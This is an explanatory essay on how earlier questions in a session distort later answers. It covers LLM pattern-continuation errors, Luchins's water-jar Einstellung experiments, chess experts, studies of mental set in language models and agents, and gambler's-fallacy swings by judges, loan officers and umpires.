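# How Earlier Questions in a Session Cause Errors on Later Ones, in People and Language Models

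## What it means for one question to affect the next

When a person or a language model answers a series of questions, the earlier questions can affect the later answers. Psychologists and survey researchers call any change in answers caused by the order of the questions an *order effect*. They have studied such effects in people for most of a century, in puzzles, opinion polls and court rulings. The same issue arises with language models because most people ask them more than one question. If a teacher gives a model thirty essays to mark, for example, the last essay may get a different mark from the one it would have got alone.

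A user might give a chat model one word at a time and ask whether it is spelled correctly. The first ten words, such as *necessary*, *rhythm* and *calendar*, are all correct, and the model answers "yes" each time. The eleventh is *seperate*, and the model answers "yes" again, although it correctly answers "no" when asked about that word alone. In a *pattern-continuation error* like this one, a wrong answer follows the pattern of the earlier answers, but the same question would have been answered correctly in isolation. People make such errors too, as Abraham Luchins found in 1942 with his water-jar problems.

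A *session* is one continuous conversation, and its *history* is everything in it before the current question, including the model's own answers. Each question or case is an *item*. To find out how a history affects the answer to an item, an experimenter picks one *probe item*, here *seperate*, and compares the answers to it after different histories. The *isolated baseline* is the answer to the probe item in a new session with no history.

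### Comparing an answer with and without its history

A model that gets *seperate* wrong on its own as well has a spelling problem, and the ten earlier words are irrelevant to it. The test for an effect of history is therefore a comparison of two probabilities:

P(answer | item, history) and P(answer | item alone)

The vertical bar means "given". If the two are equal, the history made no difference to that answer. If they differ, and the history was the only difference between the two conditions, then earlier items or answers influenced the later answer, which is called *carryover*. To test for an order effect, we instead compare two sessions that contain the same items in different orders. Carryover is usually why the results of such sessions differ, since moving an item also changes its history.

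The comparison uses probabilities because a model's answer to the same input can vary by chance from run to run. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model correctly answers "no" to *seperate* in 98 of 100 new sessions, but in only 80 of 100 sessions that begin with the ten correct words. The history lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. About two of the 20 wrong answers would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which two. One wrong answer in one transcript is therefore reason to suspect a pattern-continuation error, but not proof of one.

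The isolated baseline is harder to get with people than with models, which can easily be asked the question again in a new session. Experimenters can't erase a student's memory before asking again, so they usually give different histories to different groups and compare the averages.

Earlier questions can reasonably influence later answers. If ten invoices from one supplier turn out to be genuine, the eleventh is somewhat more likely to be genuine too, and a clerk who leans that way in a doubtful case is using evidence. But a proofreader can tell that *seperate* is misspelled from its letters alone, so the ten words checked before it should not affect the answer.

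Carryover can go in either direction. *Assimilation* moves an answer towards earlier ones, as when ten yeses make another "yes" more likely. *Contrast* moves an answer away from earlier answers or items. A middling essay may get a low mark after ten brilliant ones because it looks poor beside them, and a checker who has passed ten words in a row may feel that a mistake is due and reject a correct one. A pattern-continuation error is assimilation that produces a wrong answer. When the eleventh word is correct, the same bias towards "yes" produces the right answer and makes the model look better than it is.

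Average accuracy can miss carryover altogether. Suppose a test asks whether words are spelled correctly, and half of them are. If earlier questions raise the share of "yes" answers by ten percentage points for both correct and misspelt words, accuracy rises by ten points on the correct words and falls by ten on the misspelt ones, so average accuracy doesn't change. Anyone looking for carryover therefore has to count answers separately for items whose right answer is "yes" and items whose right answer is "no".

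### How a session feeds answers back

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The computation depends on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. An ordinary chat does not change them, so the model answers the eleventh question with the same weights it used for the first.

The input is what changes. At the first turn it consists of any instructions from the company running the service, plus the user's question. The model produces an answer token by token. When the user asks the next question, the software adds both the answer and the new question to the transcript and supplies the whole of it to the model again. By the eleventh turn the model is drawing its answer from

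P(a₁₁ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …, q₁₀, a₁₀, q₁₁)

where each q is a question and each a is an answer. In a new session it would draw from P(a₁₁ | q₁₁), with the same weights. Any systematic difference between the two has to come through the transcript.

The answers in that formula are the model's own earlier output, now used as input in the same way as the user's words. A mistake at the third turn, even a chance one, is part of the input from which the model computes its fourth answer. A model's error rate may rise because its history contains its own earlier errors. Researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Experimenters can also write a model's history by hand, including answers it never gave, and observe what follows, which they can't do with people.

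Language model services commonly store intermediate results to avoid reprocessing earlier text at each turn, which saves money without changing the input. When a conversation exceeds the maximum input length, the software may cut or summarise the oldest turns. Some services also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, so a new session is not an isolated baseline when that feature is on.

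Feeding answers back can do harm because models pick up patterns in their input, an ability that also accounts for much of their usefulness. Given the text "cheese: fromage; bread: pain; milk:", a model will normally continue with "lait", even though the text contains no instruction to translate into French. The model infers the task from two examples, with no change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Training encourages this ability because lists in ordinary text usually keep to the same pattern.

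The ten spelling answers can also work as examples, but they fit two tasks, "answer yes if the spelling is correct" and "answer yes". Only the user's instruction favours the first task, because both give the same answers for the first ten words. They first differ on the eleventh.

A run of identical answers is weak evidence about the task when the items explain it, and seems strong only when the items are ignored. Given ten correctly spelt words, a checker who is right 98% of the time would say "yes" to all of them with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Someone who always says "yes" would do so with probability 1, so the ten answers favour the rule "always say yes" by a factor of only about 1.2. If we ignore the words and assume that half of all words are misspelt, a good checker would produce ten yeses only about once in a thousand lists, and the same answers seem to be overwhelming evidence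 for the rule. This argument does not assume that a model performs the calculation. A single earlier "no" to a misspelt word would have ruled out the rule, so we would expect a mixed history to affect later answers less than a uniform one.

### Position in a list

Psychology has two well-known findings about how earlier material affects later performance, and writers on language models sometimes apply the names of these findings to any effect of earlier context. One is the *serial-position effect*, in which performance on an item depends on its position in a list.

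In a classic 1962 experiment, Bennet Murdock tested 103 psychology students in six groups. The lists ran from 10 to 40 words, presented at a rate of one word every second or every two seconds, and the students then recalled as many words as they could in any order (Simply Psychology, *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*). The words came from a pool of 4,000 common English words, and the students had 90 seconds for recall (Tarnow, 2016, *First direct evidence of two stages in free recall*). Plotted against a word's position in the list, the chance of recall forms a lopsided U. It is fairly high for the first few words, low and flat through the middle, and rises steeply over about the last eight.

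Eugen Tarnow, an independent researcher, has reanalysed Murdock's data several times. The table combines the group sizes with figures from two more of his papers. *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined* gives the total number of words recalled and compares recall of the first word with recall of the least-recalled word in the middle of the list. *Single Parameter Model for Free Recall* gives the average for the last four words.

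| Words in list | Seconds per word | Students | Total words recalled | First word's recall ÷ worst middle word's | Average recall of last four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 2 | 19 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2 | 15 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 1 | 19 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 1 | 16 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.74 |

Students who heard 40 words recalled about eight of them, and roughly three of the eight came from the last four positions. Of the two groups that heard 20 words, the one that heard them at a slower pace recalled about one and a half more words in total. Both groups recalled the last four words equally well, so the extra time must have helped with earlier words.

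Memory accounts for this shape. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall* (1969), Rundus and Atkinson recorded people rehearsing aloud as they studied a list of words. People rehearsed the early words more than the rest, and the more they rehearsed a word, the more likely they were to recall it. The last words have a different advantage because they are still fresh in memory. Simply Psychology describes a 1966 experiment in which Glanzer and Cunitz had soldiers count aloud for 30 seconds between the end of a list and recall. The counting removed the advantage of the last words and barely affected recall of the others.

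Psychologists still argue over which memory mechanism produces the curve. In the best-known model, by Atkinson and Shiffrin, people rehearse a few items at a time in a small buffer, and some of those items pass into a more lasting store. Tarnow objects that a simplified version of this model predicts the same advantage for the first word at either pace, a ratio of about 1.7, but Murdock's students averaged 1.9 at the slow pace and 3.3 at the fast one.

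The experiment has no equivalent of the ten yeses, because the students gave no answers until the list was over and so had no pattern of answers to continue while they listened. Their typical error was to leave out a word, and a word was more likely to be left out if it was in the middle of the list. A chat model also differs from the students because the software puts the earlier turns back into its input each time. The model may still use some parts of a long input less well than others. That would be a serial-position effect, but it would not show that the model was copying its earlier answers.

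### Word priming

*Priming* is a change in the response to one stimulus caused by recent exposure to a related one. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed twelve high-school students pairs of letter strings, one above the other. The students pressed a "yes" key if both were real words and a "no" key otherwise. Some pairs were commonly associated words, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The experimenters made unrelated pairs by swapping the partners, giving BREAD with DOCTOR and NURSE with BUTTER.

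The students took 855 milliseconds on average to say "yes" to associated pairs and 940 to unassociated ones. Because both sets contained the same words and required the same key, neither harder words nor a different response can explain the 85-millisecond gap. For eleven of the twelve students, the gap was more than 30 milliseconds. In a second experiment, twelve other students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both non-words), and took 1,055 milliseconds for associated pairs and 1,172 for unassociated ones. Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested that people check the upper string and then the lower one, and that memory may hold associated words close together, which would make the second check quicker.

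Both strings were on the screen at once, so this was strictly an effect within one item. It also appears when the words come one after the other. People recognise NURSE as a word sooner after DOCTOR than after BUTTER, and *Processing Facilitation in a Lexical Decision Task* treats this as a fundamental finding of such experiments. Word priming of this kind is robust. Researchers also made bolder claims about social behaviour, for instance that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly, but many of those claims failed to replicate in other laboratories.

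Priming also differs from continuing a pattern, because a single related word can produce it without a run of similar answers beforehand. The main result is a difference in speed between correct responses. Where accuracy changed, it improved, and in the second experiment the students made errors on 2.4% of associated pairs and 8.7% of unassociated ones. The distinction is not entirely clear, because *Processing Facilitation in a Lexical Decision Task* reports that part of the priming effect is response bias, a greater readiness to give one particular answer. But that bias comes from the related word and doesn't require a series of earlier answers.

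In the 1971 data, students wrongly pressed "yes" 27.6% of the time when a real word stood above a non-word, far more often than they erred on any other kind of pair. This is the closest result in the data to a pattern-continuation error, and it has nothing to do with association. Meyer and Schvaneveldt thought that the students sometimes stopped after finding one real word and never checked the other string. On this account, the students answered too early, although the result looks like carryover from the upper string to the lower.

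### Three things that can pass for carryover

Suppose a model makes more mistakes towards the end of a series of several hundred spelling questions. We can conclude that its earlier answers misled it only after ruling out simpler explanations.

Errors may come late in a session because the items were sorted. People who build test sets often group questions by topic, difficulty or correct answer, and if the hard words come last, errors will cluster there even in a model with no carryover. Asking each item in its own session reveals this, because the model will still get the same words wrong. *Counterbalancing* also reveals it, by using several orders in which each item appears equally often in each position or after each of the other items. Grouping by correct answer creates long runs of one answer, which could cause real carryover, so late errors can come from both item difficulty and carryover.

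The isolated baseline can't separate the effect of earlier questions and answers from the effect of longer input, because a session with ten earlier questions differs from a new one in both content and length. If length alone lowers accuracy, ten mixed answers or an equally long passage about gardening would lower it as much as ten yeses. Testing whether the run of yeses matters therefore requires comparing histories of equal length, some with that pattern and some without it.

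Finally, the program that marks the answers may fail to parse them. Most large tests use software that looks for a fixed form, such as a bare "yes" or "no". The model may keep to that form when asked about *seperate* in a new session, but after ten turns of friendly conversation it may write "Close, but the second *e* should be an *a*." This reply is correct, but it doesn't contain the word "no" that the program is searching for. The score therefore falls only in the long sessions, even though the earlier turns changed the model's wording and not its judgement. If the program also counts every reply without a "no" as a "yes", it will record a pattern-continuation error that the model didn't make.

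## Luchins's water jars: a practised method applied where it no longer fits

In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiment, people solved a series of arithmetic puzzles about measuring water. Each puzzle gives the capacities of three jars, A, B and C, and a target amount. The jars have no markings, so the solver can only fill them, empty them and pour from one into another. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice. That leaves 127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100 units in B, so the method is B − A − 2C.

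*When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (Sovansky and Ohlsson, 2016) lists Luchins's ten problems, which follow a simple warm-up. The last two columns of the table below show the long method's result and whether a shorter method works.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | none |
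| 3 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 4 | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | 21 | none |
| 5 | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 | none |
| 6 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 7 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 8 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | **42** | A − C |
| 9 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 10 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

The first five problems give practice in the long method. Problem 6 looks the same, but can be solved by either the long method or 23 − 3. In problem 8, the long method gives 42 instead of 25, and only 28 − 3 works. For comparison, Luchins also gave the later problems to people who had not done the first five.

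### Longer routes and failures

Practised people mostly kept to the long method. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one of Luchins's studies of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to problems 6 and 7 used the long method. Nearly everyone in the unpractised groups used the short one. Luchins called this tendency to keep using a practised method the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for attitude or setting. Psychologists also call it *mental set*.

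A long solution to problem 6 is inefficient but correct, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. Errors appear only at problem 8. When Luchins gave the series to schoolchildren under ordinary conditions, about 70% used the long method where a short one was available, and 58% failed problem 8. Many people declared it impossible, although a control group given only that problem solved it quickly.

Giving up on problem 8 is clearly carryover, since the same problem is easy without the practice. But someone who answers "impossible" has noticed that the old method doesn't work and has failed to find another, so this is not quite a pattern-continuation error. Some of Luchins's participants did make that error, by writing down B − A − 2C anyway. A plain failure rate counts both mistakes together.

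Luchins had some of the practised children write "Don't be blind" on their papers just before the problems that could be solved by a short method. More than half then used that method on the remaining problems. The warning didn't say what to look for, and some children took it as just more words to remember. Other remedies did less well. In a 1950 abstract, reproduced by the software company Psychology Software Tools, Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote that attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had been ineffective on the whole. They had even tried real jars and liquid, with little success, according to Shulman.

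Children failed much more often under time pressure. Luchins told one group of 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would count towards their grades, and the experimenters remarked on how slow they were. Only three solved problem 8. Such pressure might also make unpractised children fail, so the result does not show how much of the increase came from mental set.

### How much practice it takes

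Luchins said that one practice problem had as much effect as several, but gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* with 81 American undergraduates, who first solved 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. The students then did two problems that either method solves, followed by one that only the short method solves.

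| Practice problems | Used the short method on both two-method problems | Solved the problem that needs the short method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem made most students take the longer route, but failures became common only after 20 or 40. On the two-method problems, 79 of the 81 students got both answers right. With a moderate amount of practice, mental set made these students less efficient without making them less accurate.

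The groups were small, with between 9 and 21 students each when worked out from the percentages, so the 43% in the bottom row is six people out of 14. The students with 40 practice problems had also been working for longer, and might have been bored or tired. A group that did 40 problems needing various methods would have settled whether this mattered. But tiredness seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because these students solved 98% of their practice problems and took only 18 seconds over the last one, compared with 32 seconds for students who had only one. Tiredness also can't explain the effect of a single practice problem.

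Sovansky and Ohlsson found more failures with less practice. They gave Luchins's original series to 67 students and compared those with the largest and smallest *working memory*, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. On problem 8, 59% of the large-capacity group and 68% of the small-capacity group were correct, while both groups scored at least 82% on every other problem. The study had no unpractised group, but 95% of Crooks and McNeil's unpractised students solved the equivalent problem, so it isn't hard in itself. It is unclear why five practice problems produced so many errors in one study and none in the other.

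Across all 67 students, those with larger working memories used the short method somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.28). Sovansky and Ohlsson propose that people who can easily hold a four-step method in memory keep using it, while people who can't have to work out each problem afresh and so come across the short method.

### Is it a mistake to keep using a method that works?

The case for the defence is that a practised method usually saves effort. Shulman pointed out in 1951 that someone who knows the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and would probably take longer to stop and discover the short one. Suppose that looking for a shortcut takes *s* seconds, that a shortcut would save *t* seconds, and that the solver puts the chance of there being one at *p*. Looking is worthwhile only if

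*p* × *t* > *s*

After five problems with no shortcut, *p* seems low, and practice has made *t* small. Continuing with the practised method on problem 6 is therefore a sensible policy, even though it misses the shortcut.

Whether using a long solution counts as a fault also depends on the instructions. Crooks and McNeil asked for speed and accuracy, and a correct long solution meets that request if participants reach it quickly. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness training that used the same kind of puzzle, told participants to use the simplest and shortest solution, so a longer one than necessary broke the instructions.

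The defence has limits, though. Shulman trained ten rats to run a short path to food, then used a harness to force them along a long zigzag path about fifty times. With the harness off, they still tended to take the long path, although it saved them nothing. Saving effort on earlier problems doesn't help on problem 8 either, because the practised method gives the wrong amount there. Anyone who checks the subtraction can see that, so a solver who still fails had good reason to try another method and didn't find a one-step answer.

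### Where chess experts look

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, used chess to study why people miss the alternative. They showed expert players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the quickest. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know, in which the attacker sacrifices the queen so that the king's own pieces block its escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. A separate group saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

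None of the experts shown the first position found the three-move mate, and all of those shown the second position did. The first group said they had seen the smothered mate and were looking for a faster one. An eye-tracking camera showed that they still looked mainly at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the faster one. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, recall that when they told players the faster mate had been available, one replied, "No, it is impossible."

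The players in the eye-tracking study were Candidate Masters, well above average but below the top ranks. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that stronger players did better in a related experiment. In the position with two solutions, half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters found the short mate. When the familiar smothered mate was removed, everyone found the short one. With the familiar solution available, these players performed at about the level of people three standard deviations weaker, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

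Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye tracking with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at its part of the board throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. The experts therefore dropped a familiar idea once it clearly failed, which many of Luchins's participants could not do at problem 8. The gaze records don't show whether looking at the wrong squares caused players to miss the best move, since a player still thinking about the smothered mate will look at its squares anyway.

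These results are only partly about question order, because the smothered mate came to mind from years of play rather than from an earlier item in the session. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes this kind of long-term set, based on expertise, from the short-term set that comes from repeating one method for a few minutes. The chess work does include one comparison that tests the effect of an earlier position. Experts who went straight to the one-solution position solved it in 37 seconds on average, while comparable experts who had first struggled with the two-solution position took 78. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the delay to the lingering influence of the familiar solution, but some of it may have been time spent working out what had changed on a nearly identical board.

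### Do language models get stuck in a method?

One might expect a language model to show the same effect, because five solved jar problems, like the ten spelling answers, fit two possible tasks: "use B − A − 2C" and "reach the target by any route".

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect with twelve short sums. Six were "complex" problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. The other six had a shortcut, as in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel, leaving 5 + 9. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 attempted each type of problem both without the other type and after it. The study also compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

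Putting problems of the other type first raised accuracy in eight of the twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one. Higher accuracy doesn't rule out mental set, because a model can get more answers right while using a longer method. The relevant measure is the number of steps, which mental set should increase when complex problems come before shortcut problems. But wherever a model solved any shortcut problems, it took one step with the ordinary prompt and three with the step-by-step prompt, whether or not complex problems came first.

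Haq and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models show mental set, because the models took more steps when prompted to reason step by step. But the extra steps come from the instruction to write them out, and have nothing to do with earlier problems. The step counts are also poor evidence of method, because a model that prints "14" straight away has taken one visible step whether it cancelled the sevens or did the full sum internally.

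The accuracy figures may also be unreliable, because three of the twelve answers printed in the paper are wrong. For 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, for example, the paper gives 11, but the right answer is 14. If the researchers marked with this key, a model that did every sum correctly would score five out of six on the complex problems and four out of six on the shortcut problems. Those are the highest scores in the study, and GPT-4o got both with step-by-step prompts. It may therefore have made no mistakes, and its lower score on the easier shortcut problems may come from the marking. The sums also include nothing like problem 8, since the long method always gives the right answer.

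*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) has "Einstellung" in its full title, but it tests distraction within a single puzzle rather than the effect of earlier ones. It used 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, which suggests historical figures, but Castro belongs with other gay neighbourhoods such as Canal Street. GPT-4, now several generations old, did much worse than expert human players, and adding more solved puzzles to the prompt did not help. The misleading words were all in the puzzle being solved, so the models would have faced them even without any earlier questions.

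*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) comes closer to Luchins's design. It tested *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In the main experiment, agents scheduled meetings over 90 turns with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others failed. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session at turn 40 and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. The agents were not told when the working group changed.

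All three continuations began from the same saved session, so neither length nor earlier content can explain a difference between them. The table gives the share of post-split turns on which the agent completed its task, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
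| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when the working tools were ones that had never worked before. GPT-5.5's performance dropped least, mainly because it tended to call several groups of tools at once. This was wasteful, but the calls usually included the right group. The other models more often settled into a fixed routine, and sometimes kept to it for many turns while the calls failed.

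Mental set explains some of this, but probably not all of it. An agent that had tried group C early and seen it fail had a reason to avoid it. Ye also notes that going back to the old tools shows persistence only if the agent had settled on them before, and some agents never had. The task also differs from the water jars in that an agent could discover a broken tool only by calling it, while a solver can work out from the numbers 28, 76, 3 and 25 alone that the old method fails.

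Ye also tested a remedy, an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The score multiplied together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so shares of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's average from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved, MiMo from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32. Although this instruction spelled out what to do, unlike "Don't be blind", it worked only for the two more capable models.

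No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given current reasoning models the plain version of Luchins's test. In that version, a run of problems with one method leads up to a problem where that method fails, and the same final problem is also asked alone for comparison. It is therefore an open question whether the models would fail problem 8 after practice. The test would be cheap to run, but it would need new numbers, because the originals were almost certainly in the models' training data. Crooks and McNeil similarly had to exclude 16 students who had already heard of the water jars.

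## Judges, loan officers and umpires: when people swing away from their last decision

Professionals who make one decision after another tend to make the opposite error from Luchins's participants, who kept using a method after it had stopped working. These professionals are slightly less likely to say "yes" if their last answer was "yes". *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found this in American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires.

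The judges' records cover asylum rulings in American immigration courts from 1985 to 2013. The loan officers took part in an experiment by other researchers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Officers approved or rejected six real applications in each session. A bank had already processed these applications, so the experimenters could compare each decision with the loan's history. The umpires' records cover the 2008 to 2012 Major League seasons. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a "strike" if it passed through a defined zone over home plate and a "ball" if it didn't. A tracking system recorded where each pitch went, to within a square centimetre.

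In the table, a "yes" means asylum granted, a loan approved or a strike called. The last two rows show how far the chance of another yes falls, in percentage points, compared with the chance of a yes after one or two noes.

| | Asylum judges | Loan officers | Umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 357 | 188 | 127 |
| Decisions | 150,357 | 9,168 | about 1.5 million |
| Share of yeses | 29% | 73% | 31% |
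| Fall after one yes | 0.5 (3.3 in selected cases) | 8.1 (flat pay only) | 0.9 (1.5 for uninterrupted calls) |
| Fall after two yeses | 5.5 (selected cases) | 7.5 (all pay schemes) | 1.3 (2.1 for uninterrupted calls) |

The fall of 0.5 points across all asylum rulings is barely distinguishable from chance. Many judges grant or refuse nearly every claim from certain countries, which leaves little room for a swing. The selected cases exclude those judges and include only pairs of the same type, either voluntary applications or defences against deportation, that a judge heard on the same day.

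A fall of *d* in the chance of a yes changes a smaller share of the verdicts. If *a* is the overall share of yeses, the share of verdicts that come out differently is

2 × *d* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose half of all verdicts are yeses, and a yes is 10 points less likely after a yes than after a no (*d* = 10 points). The chance of a yes is then 45% after a yes and 55% after a no, rather than 50% both times, so 5 verdicts in 100 change. Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of verdicts change in the selected asylum cases and 2.6% among loan officers on flat pay.

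### Ruling out the order of the cases

These falls would be weak evidence that people swing away from their last decision if strong and weak cases happened to alternate. More often, though, similar cases arrive together. When a war breaks out, an immigration court may hear many strong claims close together, and a judge who decides each one on its merits will grant several in a row. Those decisions will look like assimilation, where each decision pulls the next one toward it, and this clustering may hide a real swing the other way.

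Immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival. Judges therefore can't choose or reorder their cases, but a surge of strong claims still reaches every judge in the court, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for the other judges' recent rulings. In slides on the same work, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) also checked whether weaker cases tended to follow a grant. Based on the applicants' recorded characteristics, the case after a grant was very slightly stronger. Unless the records miss something important about the claims, any remaining clustering would make the swing look smaller than it was.

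Pitches don't come in random order either, because pitchers adapt to the state of the game. After a called strike, the next pitch was more likely to be a true strike. But the umpire's call should depend only on where the ball went. The researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place, so any remaining effect of the previous call is a mistake.

Differences between judges can also look like carryover. In New York, over one four-year period, two judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and three others granted more than 80%. Suppose two judges with equal caseloads each rule at random, with no carryover, one granting 10% of claims and the other 80%. When their rulings are pooled, a grant follows a grant 72% of the time but follows a denial only 23% of the time, because most grants come from the lenient judge.

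In a short series, comparing each ruling with the same judge's average can make rulings seem to swing away from the previous one even when they don't. If a loan officer approves four of six loans, the other five files include three approvals (60%) when the current loan is approved and four (80%) when it is rejected. Chen and colleagues avoided this by excluding the current ruling, or the current loan session, from their averages.

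The loan experiment had a version of the same flaw. In 85% of sessions, exactly four of the six loans were good, so a good loan was less likely after another good one than after a bad one, and even a perfectly accurate officer would have seemed to swing. But adjusting for the true quality of the current loan only reduced the fall in approvals after an approval from 8.1 to 7.1 percentage points among officers on flat pay. The officers were not told about the fixed mix, and the swing vanished under pay schemes that gave them more reason to exploit it.

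### Pay, experience and time

Those schemes differed in how they rewarded accuracy. On flat pay, officers received 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. A second scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for any rejection. The third paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and deducted 100 for approving a bad one. On flat pay, officers were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had just approved one, while under the other two schemes the drop was about zero. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the drop was 22.5 points on flat pay and about 5 under each of the other schemes.

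The flat-pay result may not reflect a false belief about streaks. Officers on that scheme earned most by approving everything, so they must have had some other motive for rejecting loans, such as professional pride or concern for their reputation. Someone who approves for the money and rejects an occasional file to look careful will also tend to approve just after a rejection.

More experienced judges swung less. In the selected asylum cases, the swing was 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years in the job and 1.6 points for those with more, and it also shrank as individual judges gained experience. Loan officers who spent longer on a file also swung less. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced people may misunderstand chance as badly as anyone else but rely more on the evidence in front of them.

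Gaps between decisions probably mattered too. Excluding the extreme judges, the chance of a grant fell after a previous grant by 1.1 points when the earlier case could be from the day before and by 1.6 when both were on the same day, although that difference could be random. The umpires give firmer evidence, because their tendency to go against their last call was clearly stronger when the batter didn't swing between the two calls. Similarity between cases had a stronger effect. After a grant, the judges' chance of granting the next case fell by 2.0 points if the next applicant came from a different country and by 6.2 if the two applicants shared a nationality.

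### The gambler's fallacy and its rivals

Chen and colleagues think the main cause is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a random sequence ought to alternate more than it does. After three heads in a row, many people feel that tails is due, although the chance of tails on a fair coin is still 50%. After a strong case, a judge with the same intuition may expect the next one to be weak.

"Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy" adapts a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which a judge acts as if cases were balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. With five "grant" balls and five "deny" balls, the first draw has a 50% chance of being a grant. After one grant, four of the nine remaining balls are grants (44%), and after two, three of eight (38%). The true chance is 50% for every case. The judge combines this mistaken expectation with the evidence, so the expectation should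 matter most when the evidence is weak.

Umpires swung away from their last call more on close pitches than on obvious ones, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. For pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the strike zone, they were 3.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after a strike than after a ball. For obvious pitches, the difference was only 0.2 points. The pattern could have another cause, though, because almost any small bias will change more close calls than easy ones.

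A private quota would also make judges swing away from their last decision, since a judge who wants to grant about three claims in ten has fewer left after each grant. But under a quota, a grant should have the same effect whether it came in the last case or the one before. Judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, but only 0.8 points less likely after a grant and then a denial. The umpires also reacted mainly to their latest call. The loan officers reacted more to the decision before last, which fits neither explanation, although they made far fewer decisions.

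The umpires' swing away from their last call was smaller after a mistaken call (0.7 points) than after a correct one (1.8 points), the opposite of what we would expect if they were making up for doubtful calls. Judges might understand chance but fear that a run of grants will look lenient. That fear can't explain the loan officers' swing, because nobody outside the experiment saw the order of their verdicts.

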